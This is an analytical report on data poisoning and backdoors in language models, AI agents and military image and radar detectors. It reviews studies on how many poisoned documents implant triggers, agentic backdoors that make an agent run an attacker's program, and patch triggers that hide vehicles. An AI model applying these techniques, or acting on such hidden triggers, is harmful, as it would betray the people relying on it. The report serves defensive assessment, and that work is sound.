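Many developers start from a ready-made model, and an attacker can reach them by publishing a corrupted one or by taking over a trusted publisher's account. The best-documented such attacks involve ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The models exploited a common file format that can run hidden code when a user opens the file. A year later, investigators were still finding models there that exploited the same weakness.

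An article in War on the Rocks argues that backdoors are an established feature of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It cites a count by the security firm Protect AI of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The count is good evidence that people misuse the site and that users download carelessly. But a suspicious file may contain a virus, or nothing harmful at all, so the count is weak evidence that anyone trained the models on poisoned examples.

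Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures, checksums (codes that work like the image hashes), reputable suppliers and tests on an isolated machine. These measures are effective against a stranger who swaps one file for another, but much less effective against a dishonest publisher, whose signature will be genuine. The tests may also miss a backdoor if the testers never try its trigger.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

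The possibility of a dishonest publisher is central to the American argument about Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies were widely adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They warned that the models' behaviour could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

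The investigation examined three companies in detail, none of them a defence contractor. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb used models from Alibaba in customer support and that DoorDash had approved several Chinese families of models. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own model on one from Moonshot AI. Of the three, Anysphere has the most plausible link to defence, because a contractor could use a coding tool to write government software. The chairmen also stress that a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A government buyer might therefore be using a Chinese model without knowing it.

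These models would give a hostile developer excellent reach. The developer controls the whole training run, like the dishonest contractor in *BadNets*, and doesn't need to get poisoned data past anyone. But this opportunity isn't evidence that a developer has planted a backdoor, and the public evidence against Chinese developers mostly concerns other faults.

Political slant is the best-documented risk. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025. According to an article in *Just Security*, they found deep ideological alignment and serious security weaknesses. A slanted model could mislead an analyst who asks it about Taiwan, but it could have acquired the slant because its developer obeyed Chinese censorship rules. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese models can carry ideology and vulnerabilities into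 foreign systems even without any action by Beijing. The same person wrote the *Just Security* article and a CNAS report on these risks, so the two aren't independent assessments.

A model whose safety rules are easy to bypass with prompts is a poor choice for sensitive work, whether or not anyone intended the weakness. Careless training would explain the weakness just as well as sabotage would.

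The finding that most resembles a backdoor comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's model was more likely to write flawed code when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, raises the possibility of intent in its title. Like a backdoor, the behaviour depends on particular words in the request. But training a model to avoid those subjects could plausibly impair its other work when they come up, and a saboteur would have little reason to choose words that seldom appear in requests for code. Showing intent would require evidence from inside the company, or a trigger too specific to have arisen by accident.

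In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on vast numbers of answers extracted from American models. If this is true, the companies deliberately broke their suppliers' rules to catch up, but it is not evidence that they sabotaged their own products.

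Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called the House report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and objected that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. That is a fair criticism of the public case, but the report also has a classified annex, so the chairmen may have seen more than they published. The objection is weaker as advice to a defence ministry, because a buyer who can't inspect a model for backdoors has to judge it partly by the supplier's motives, and an American ministry has more reason than a food delivery company to distrust a Chinese supplier.

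The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. The chairmen want to extend such restrictions to other Chinese models and to federal contract work, and to introduce an "AI bill of materials" to trace where models come from (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The bill of materials could also reveal which defence systems derive, directly or indirectly, from a public model, whether or not it is Chinese.

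### Labellers and insiders

A classifier that identifies tanks is trained on photographs that people have labelled. An attacker who controls some of the labellers can mislabel examples without altering the images. A developer can give the same image to several labellers and compare their answers, which will catch one dishonest worker but not a group acting together. Language models are similarly vulnerable when contractors write or rate the answers used in fine-tuning.

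The House chairmen complained that American labelling companies were helping a rival by supplying training data to Chinese developers. Supplying that data also puts American contractors in a position to corrupt Chinese models by the same route.

Insiders have the widest reach, because a cleared employee may be able to alter data that outsiders cannot see. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack, set in 2028, by outsiders who gain an insider's knowledge. Chinese operatives steal the credentials of engineers at an American AI company, study its data filters, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict limits on access, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to detect disloyal staff. Those measures might expose the theft in their scenario, but a check of the company's stored data for unauthorised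 changes would find nothing, because the operatives never edit that data directly.

An insider may also have easier options than poisoning. Smith and Ingram note that for an attacker who already has access to a network, conventional hacking is often a more practical way to manipulate an AI system than the mathematical attacks in academic papers. The attacker could, for example, replace the finished model and know immediately what the replacement does.

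### Objects that sensors will record

A military that trains AI only on its own surveillance can still collect poisoned data, because its cameras record territory that an adversary may control. ExecutiveGov relays an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an adversary changes how enemy vehicles look in the images used to train a target-identification system. The adversary would need access to the stored images to alter them, but it could instead alter the vehicles themselves, and the victim's own sensors would then collect the misleading examples.

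This would be a clean-label attack, since an analyst would correctly label a truck with an odd marking as a truck. The adversary needs the marking to appear in enough of the recordings that the developer selects, but normally cannot know which those are. If the vehicles carry the marking only after training, the attack is ordinary camouflage or evasion. Likewise, false reports planted in the open-source feeds that staff read during an operation mislead a system in use without corrupting its training.

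### When a closed network protects the system

Defenders can reply that the most important military systems learn from classified sensor data on networks with no internet connection, and for some systems this is a strong reply. For example, a lapsed web domain or a false Wikipedia edit cannot affect a classifier trained from scratch on a navy's own sonar recordings, with labels supplied by cleared staff. An adversary would have to use insiders or compromised suppliers, or control the sounds its own ships make near the navy's microphones.

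A closed network does not protect a system from poisoned public data it learned from before it was moved there. A commercial language model keeps the same weights when it is installed on a closed network. An image classifier may also be trained first on public photographs and then on secret ones, so its final dataset can be entirely classified even though outsiders could reach its first. Hershkovitz's argument that poisoned public data could end up in classified work therefore holds, as far as access is concerned, for systems built on models trained on public data.

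Nobody outside government can say how many defence systems fall into each group. Banerjee and Aarne cite a rise in the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Those totals show how fast the department was buying, but not whether the products were trained on data from the open web or from a submarine's hydrophones.

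## How much poison a language model needs

An attacker who gets text into a training set must supply enough of it to change the model. Researchers used to express this amount as a share of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of it in a 2024 experiment. For a large model, that share is hundreds of millions of tokens, so the largest models seemed the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in what were then the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or the AI company Anthropic.

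### The 250-document experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which brought the number of combinations to 24. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

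The attack was a simple backdoor. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have tested whether a model obeys forbidden requests, for example, until later training had taught it to refuse them.

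They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens the model considers unlikely. If a model writes *T* tokens and gave the *t*-th of them probability *p*ₜ, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

A model choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

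All four model sizes learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, and none learned it from 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In the charts in Anthropic's own account of the work, perplexity after the trigger stayed low until a model had trained on somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes nearly coincide, but with 250 the smallest model was the least affected.

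### A fixed number instead of a fixed share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to

$$250\times 1{,}680=420{,}000\ \text{tokens},\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%$$

of the largest model's training text. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text, a share more than 20 times larger, yet the attack worked on both. If success had depended on a share of 0.1%, the attacker's task would have grown with every increase in size:

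| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 6.5 million such documents. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, bigger models take no extra work to poison. They may even be easier to poison, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to collect the attacker's pages.

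Larger models learn more from each example, which might explain why the extra clean text did so little to protect them. But the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters needed about the same number of poisoned documents to learn the backdoor whether they were trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or double, so diluting the poison seems to matter little even at a fixed model size. This is plausibly because ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the link between the trigger and the behavior it sets off. A false claim about a real country or politician would not have that advantage, since plenty of accurate text covers the same subject.

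The finding also doesn't extend to attacks meant to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) still models this damage as a function of the share of the training data that is poisoned. In its model, how strongly that share affects the damage depends on the language model's size and how far its training has progressed.

### German text and harmful requests

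Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training from published, partly trained copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate.

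The team also started from copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through, and almost at the end. At all three stages, the backdoor worked well after four batches made up entirely of poison, or about 4,100 examples, which is far more than 250. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the team found that poison packed densely into a few batches has less effect per example.

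In fine-tuning, the numbers were smaller. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples, 10,000 or 100,000. A formula fitted to these results gives the success rate *A* for *k* poisoned examples in a set of *n*:

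$$A(k,n)=\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{k}}$$

According to this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. The formula describes this slow growth better than it predicts the actual numbers. It puts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, while the experiments needed 50 to 90. The team also warns that other formulas would fit about as well.

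Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model's weights, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An outsider can't choose the learning rate and usually won't know it.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a weak poison much stronger. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated output, but a fresh copy of Qwen fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered a question in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had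 written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the full mixture took, produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, produced at most 4% German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

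A simple regression model suggests why. Suppose a trait such as speaking German depends on whether the task is present (writing number lists) and whether the trigger is present (the name Michael), each coded as 1 or 0:

$$\text{trait}=a\cdot\text{task}+b\cdot\text{trigger}$$

The poisoned examples always contain both the task and the trigger, so they establish only that *a* + *b* = 1, where *a* is the weight on the task and *b* the weight on the trigger. Training tends to put the weight on the task, so the trait doesn't appear in an ordinary conversation about something else. Clean examples that contain the task without the trigger or the trait force *a* to 0 and therefore *b* to 1, so the model speaks German whenever the trigger, Michael, appears.

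The effect also occurs in models that aren't trained on their own output. In another experiment, the poison was 600 requests for a bird species, each answered with an American bird name used in 1838 but now obsolete. After fine-tuning on these alone, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%.

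These were fine-tuning experiments on small models, and the clean data had to resemble the poison closely. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison. When the team trained a second model with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, keeping the total number of examples the same, the persona appeared in only 7.7% of answers. In practice, developers who screen a suspect dataset by training a test model on it may see normal behavior, but the same data may still create a backdoor when mixed with the rest of the training data.

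### "LLMs of any size"

The 250-document result soon reached defence audiences in an exaggerated form. According to a trade article in ExecutiveGov, attackers "need only to post 250 poisoned documents online" to put a backdoor into a language model of any size. The exaggeration began with Anthropic, which headed its account "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", and with two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), who wrote in a notice with the same title as the paper that the attack works "regardless of model size or training data volume". Further down in its account, Anthropic wrote that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, but the trade article omits this caveat.

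The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far bigger. The target behaviour, producing nonsense after a rare trigger, was also about as simple as a backdoor can be. It could disrupt a system, but it wouldn't lead an analyst to a false conclusion, because anyone can see that something has gone wrong. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model slightly more favourable to one government, or teach it to leak files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful than the trade press. It says the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible, but doesn't prove that 250 documents can install a complex scheme for stealing data in a frontier model.

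The gibberish models also did not go through the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a side experiment on the German backdoor, a modest amount of corrective fine-tuning removed most of the effect.

"Post" is misleading too, because the researchers put their 250 documents straight into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much an outsider would have to publish to get that many through. They considered an attacker who leaves automated comments on other people's web pages, and simulated the process on a recent crawl of the web instead of posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Standard software for extracting text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived one developer's published filters:

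$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated tools, and it probably is for a state, but it is much more work than posting 250 documents. They also found that using a model to rewrite web text before training removes gibberish poison but preserves about two-thirds of planted claims. The best-known experiment used gibberish, which may be among the easiest kinds of poison to remove by accident.

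Anthropic also argues that the exact number of documents was never the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would enter the training set could make that page longer.

### Harder goals

Later experiments have tested backdoors meant to cause more dangerous behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen. Only the pretraining text was poisoned.

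With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts. Unpoisoned agents never did. This is the strongest evidence so far that poison planted in pretraining can survive realistic later training and cause a harmful action. But the team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the command. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the score is

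$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

and a score of 92.7% corresponds to a *p* of only about 8%. The average could be higher if some prompts are much easier than others. For an attacker whose target uses the agent all day, 8% may be plenty.

The attack also took much more poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. In a single run with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, they used only 2,500, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% with about 500,000. The way the documents were written also mattered. With the file-path trigger, presenting the same association differently had a success rate of only 3.2% at the same poisoning rate.

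*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar jump in fine-tuning, from 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The runs were meant to make an agent secretly use a software tool when it saw a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo had needed fewer than 100 to start answering in German. The models and methods differ, so the behaviour being taught can't explain the whole gap, but the result is a reason not to treat 250 as a general threshold when planning a defence. In the *SilentCall* runs, too little clean data also made the agent misbehave without the trigger, which would expose the attack.

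Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but couldn't afford to test them. The largest model trained from scratch in a published test of this kind still appears to have 13 billion parameters. Frontier developers could run a larger test, at considerable expense.

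### False claims without a trigger

A propagandist usually wants a model to repeat a false or slanted claim to anyone who asks about the subject, not only when the question contains a special phrase, as with a backdoor. The evidence shows weaker effects for this kind of poisoning, at least when the poison is introduced in pretraining.

In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues studied language models trained on medical misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their description of replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which another model wrote for about $5. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content, as judged by clinicians who did not know which model had written each passage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*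 reports that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. Comparing their answers with a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, though about one in five warnings was false.

The $5 covers only the writing of the articles, because the researchers put them into the training data themselves. The effect was also modest. Although they used more than twice as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish experiment, in a smaller body of text, the model became only somewhat less reliable and did not consistently give the attacker's answer. A small increase in harmful answers could still matter in a system that millions of people consult about vaccines, but it would be much less useful to an attacker who needs a particular analyst to believe a specific falsehood.

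In a test closer to political persuasion, Graf and colleagues measured whether planted text could make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison making up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. At the lowest rate, the largest model chose the favoured company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

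Their results also suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data, even without a trigger. Their figures imply that about 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted the smallest model's preference by 9.5 percentage points, and that about 280,000 shifted that of a model 11 times as large by 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on 11 times as much text. Other pairs of models match less closely.

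Ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the bias. At the highest poisoning rate, the largest model's shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias and the two largest kept less than 15%, the reverse of the pattern in the agent experiments. A possible reason is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions about companies in general, but doesn't change its response to a trigger that is absent from the fine-tuning data. If so, poisoning the web would be a poor way to give a finished chatbot a general slant and a better way to plant a hidden command.

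False facts are easier to implant late in training, when each example competes with fewer others. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that abruptly switched from a true answer to a false one during continued pretraining. When all the new text was poisoned, the switch sometimes came after about 100,000 tokens. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as Berlin being the capital of France. With 1,000 statements for each country, the models favoured the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests. But when a simple program used their yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards, it picked the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

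Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on such posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions didn't mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

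In that experiment, the misleading passages made up 1.76% of the tokens in the final stage of training. Someone who supplies an agency's fine-tuning data could reach that share with 100 short passages, but an attacker posting on the open web could not count on coming close to that share and would have to hope that a slight bias survived everything the developer did afterwards.

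## Poisoning systems that recognise military targets

The most serious scenarios in Hershkovitz's memorandum involve software that finds vehicles, ships or aircraft in images. Results for language models are a poor guide to such software. Its training sets can be far smaller, and its trigger must still work after a camera or radar captures it, whereas a language model receives a trigger phrase exactly as typed.

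### How a detector could learn a trigger

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label. An object detector must also find things. For each object it reports a rectangle around it (a bounding box), a class such as "tank" and a confidence score. To prepare the training data, people draw a box around every object in the pictures and label it. The training program then penalises the detector both for wrong classes and for badly placed boxes:

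$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{box}}$$

Here λ sets the weight given to the position of the box. Anything without a box counts as background, so an attacker can teach a detector to ignore an object by leaving out its box. Attackers can also change the object's class label, or make the detector report objects that aren't there.

To make a system mistake tanks for trucks, an attacker could add a checkered patch to some training pictures of tanks, label those tanks as trucks, and later paint the same patch on real tanks.

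In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) chose to test patches because these seemed feasible for a military attacker, who could attach one to their own tank. Many laboratory attacks instead add faint noise to an image while the system is in use, which an enemy could do only by breaking into well-protected equipment.

### The TNO experiment

Liezenga's team at TNO, a Dutch research institute, mainly wanted to develop a method for detecting poisoned images, but they first measured how well poisoning worked on military images. Few suitable datasets are public, so they built their own from online sources. The dataset has 1,456 images containing 2,438 objects, each labelled as a civilian car, military truck or military tank.

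The researchers took two ready-made detectors, the older YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and fine-tuned them on poisoned versions of this collection. They poisoned each picture by putting a small coloured patch in the top-left corner and changing the labels to "military truck". They then added the patch to the test pictures and counted how often the detector wrongly detected a truck.

They measured performance on clean pictures with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the detector's reports that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of real objects that it finds):

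$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that finds 60% of the objects and is right in 90% of its reports scores 72 out of 100. The score is low if either percentage is low, so a detector that reports tanks everywhere scores poorly. The ranges below cover nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
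| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The attack did badly. With 20% of the pictures poisoned, it never succeeded more than 10% of the time. The 39.4% success rate for YOLOv10 was an outlier, since the other eight patch sizes gave 24% or less at the same poisoning rate. The highest success rate, 52.2%, came from a YOLOv3 detector whose F1 score on clean pictures had fallen from 94.2 to 71.5. A developer would be unlikely to accept such a detector.

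Even these success rates probably exaggerate the patch's effect. Liezenga and colleagues found that the poisoned detectors often mistook other objects for trucks at least as frequently when there was no patch. They suspect the false labels caused these errors. A detector that couldn't make out the patch would still have learned from a collection in which 30% or 40% of the pictures had false labels, and the success rates in the table roughly follow those percentages.

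The team doubts that the attack is practical in its current form. Anyone who inspected the data or tested the detector on correctly labelled pictures could notice the large number of false labels. The team also found no clear relation between patch size and success, so an attacker would have to experiment, presumably without access to the developer's system. They call poisoning attacks on object detectors "underdeveloped" but cautiously conclude that patches could threaten military detectors, because even a 17.3% success rate might cause operational problems. It might, but if the same errors happen without the patch, the attacker has only made the detector worse and can't choose when it fails.

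The experiment doesn't show that military detectors are safe, because it tested only one method on a small set of mostly ground-level pictures. The vehicles in those pictures were fairly large, whereas a drone sees small vehicles from above. The team also inserted every patch digitally.

### Triggers in front of a real camera

A patch on a moving tank can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and from many angles. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured how much position matters, using a different type of detector and about 118,000 everyday photographs. They trained the detector with a conventional trigger that was always in the top-left corner. The trigger made the detector give the wrong class in 85.2% of attempts when it was in that corner, but in 4.5% on average when they moved it around the picture. TNO's patches were also in the top-left corner, so its success rates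 might well have been lower with patches on vehicles.

Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from many angles and pasted the images into the training pictures at random sizes and positions. The mug caused the system to assign the wrong class in 82.6% of attempts, averaged across positions. A standard measure of accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 72.2 to 70.2. Two other versions of the attack, which made the system fail to detect objects, succeeded in an average of 91% and 99% of attempts.

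These attacks poisoned a large share of the training pictures, 30% to change an object's class and 70% to make the detector miss objects. The attacker also controlled the whole training run, as a supplier could if it published a finished detector for others to download. The team pasted the mug into the test pictures as well and never tested the detector on a scene with a real mug, although the paper calls its attack practical.

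One of the team's side experiments supports TNO's suspicion about false labels. When they used a faint trigger that the detector couldn't reliably pick out, it correctly labelled only 40% to 60% of objects in clean pictures, compared with more than 90% with a solid trigger. They concluded that the detector had learned to associate ordinary objects with the false label because it couldn't learn the trigger.

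Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, trained four detectors using pictures of traffic signs with blue squares added digitally, then tested them on photographs of signs with real squares. The squares hid 93% to 98% of signs from the detectors in digital tests and 60% to 85% in the photographs. The photographs came from a different collection, which may account for some of the drop.

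Their attack poisoned half the pictures and changed the training program to penalise the detector whenever it recognised a sign with a square on it. An outsider who can only supply data can't change the training program. Dunnett and colleagues argue that data poisoning alone is unreliable against detectors, because adding more poison to earlier disappearance attacks either didn't help much or badly damaged accuracy on clean pictures. One such attack hid 62% of digitally marked signs from one detector but only 15% of signs with real squares.

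They also found a flaw in how earlier studies counted success. A detector can draw two boxes around one object and give them different classes. In one test of an older attack, 96% of marked signs received the attacker's label, but 86% also kept their correct label. Earlier studies would have counted nearly all of these as successes, although an operator who saw both "tank" and "truck" on the same vehicle would have reason to look again. But with YOLOv5, the same attack left the correct label on only 3% of digitally marked signs and 22% of physically marked ones, so poisoned data alone can sometimes be enough to suppress the correct label.

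*TransCAB* (2022) provides the strongest evidence that an attacker needs to poison very little data. Its trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. The researchers poisoned 20 of 14,041 training pictures, or 0.14%, and filmed people wearing the shirt in 16 videos, indoors and outdoors. In three runs with carefully chosen pictures, the detector missed the wearer about 90% to 94% of the time. The developer controlled the training, and the labels looked correct to a human inspector. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), similar triggers had worked almost every time in most filmed scenes, but in that study the attacker supplied the model.

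The T-shirt attack was fragile, though. With 20 pictures chosen at random, it hid the wearer 94% of the time in one run and 59% in another. When the researchers trained one type of detector on pictures prepared for another, the success rate fell to 36%. The attacker also had to know how the developer would resize the pictures. Hiding a person in a patterned shirt from an ordinary camera is also much easier than hiding a vehicle from a drone.

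### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radio echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. It works at night and through cloud, but the grain in its pictures can hide a trigger. Many researchers test on MSTAR, a public collection of radar pictures that two US military research bodies produced. The pictures show tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other vehicles. Each has one vehicle in the centre, so the model only has to classify the vehicle, without having to find it first.

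Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, poisoned only the background of pictures of vehicles. In every training picture, they changed the brightness of one background pixel so that it revealed the type of vehicle. The model, a compact kind based on mathematics from quantum physics, learned to rely on that pixel. It correctly classified 99.3% of test pictures with the altered pixel but only 92.7% of clean ones, compared with 99.1% for a model trained on clean data. When the team instead added a faint pattern to the whole background, different for each vehicle type, accuracy was 99.9% on altered pictures and 82.2% on clean ones.

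This attack uses no trigger and leaves every label correct. A developer who tests the model on part of the same poisoned collection would get an excellent score and discover the problem only in use. But the attacker has to alter every picture (6,626 in the training set alone) and know what each one shows, so the most plausible attacker is whoever supplies the collection. The attacker also can't choose which vehicles the model gets wrong.

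The same kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Scharf and colleagues say classifiers trained on MSTAR commonly rely on the background, and *SRAW-Attack* (2026), a study of evasion, shows a radar classifier giving more weight to the background than to the vehicle. If a radar system failed this way during a war, investigators could struggle to tell sabotage from careless data collection.

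A radar backdoor needs much less poisoned data when several organisations train a model together. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated federated learning with ten participants, one to five of them malicious. The malicious participants added a small bright spot, disguised as radar grain, to between 10% and 50% of their own pictures and gave those pictures a false label.

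When the central server simply averaged the participants' updates, one malicious participant could make the model give pictures with the bright spot the attacker's label 85.2% of the time, while accuracy on clean pictures was 92.8%. With three malicious participants, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to 83.5%. The attack also worked on radar pictures of ships. Hou and colleagues designed a defence that cut the success rate with one malicious participant to 2.8%.

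If all ten participants hold equal amounts of data, one who poisons 10% to 50% of its own pictures corrupts only 1% to 5% of the total, far less than in TNO's experiment. But this attacker has more power, because it controls its own part of the training and can change settings as well as data. The server also never receives the pictures, so allied armed forces that trained a model this way to avoid sharing secret images would find it harder to detect poison in one another's data.

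### Why the shares are so large

Language models learned a simple backdoor when 0.00016% of their training text was poisoned. In most of these image experiments, the poisoned share of the training data was more than 100,000 times larger, but the number of poisoned examples was often similar.

| Study | Data | Share poisoned | Number poisoned | Does the attacker control training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
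| Liezenga and colleagues | Vehicle pictures | 20–40% | Fewer than 600 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Everyday pictures | 30% or 70% | About 35,000 or 83,000 | Yes |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Traffic signs | 50% | Up to about 1,250 | Yes |
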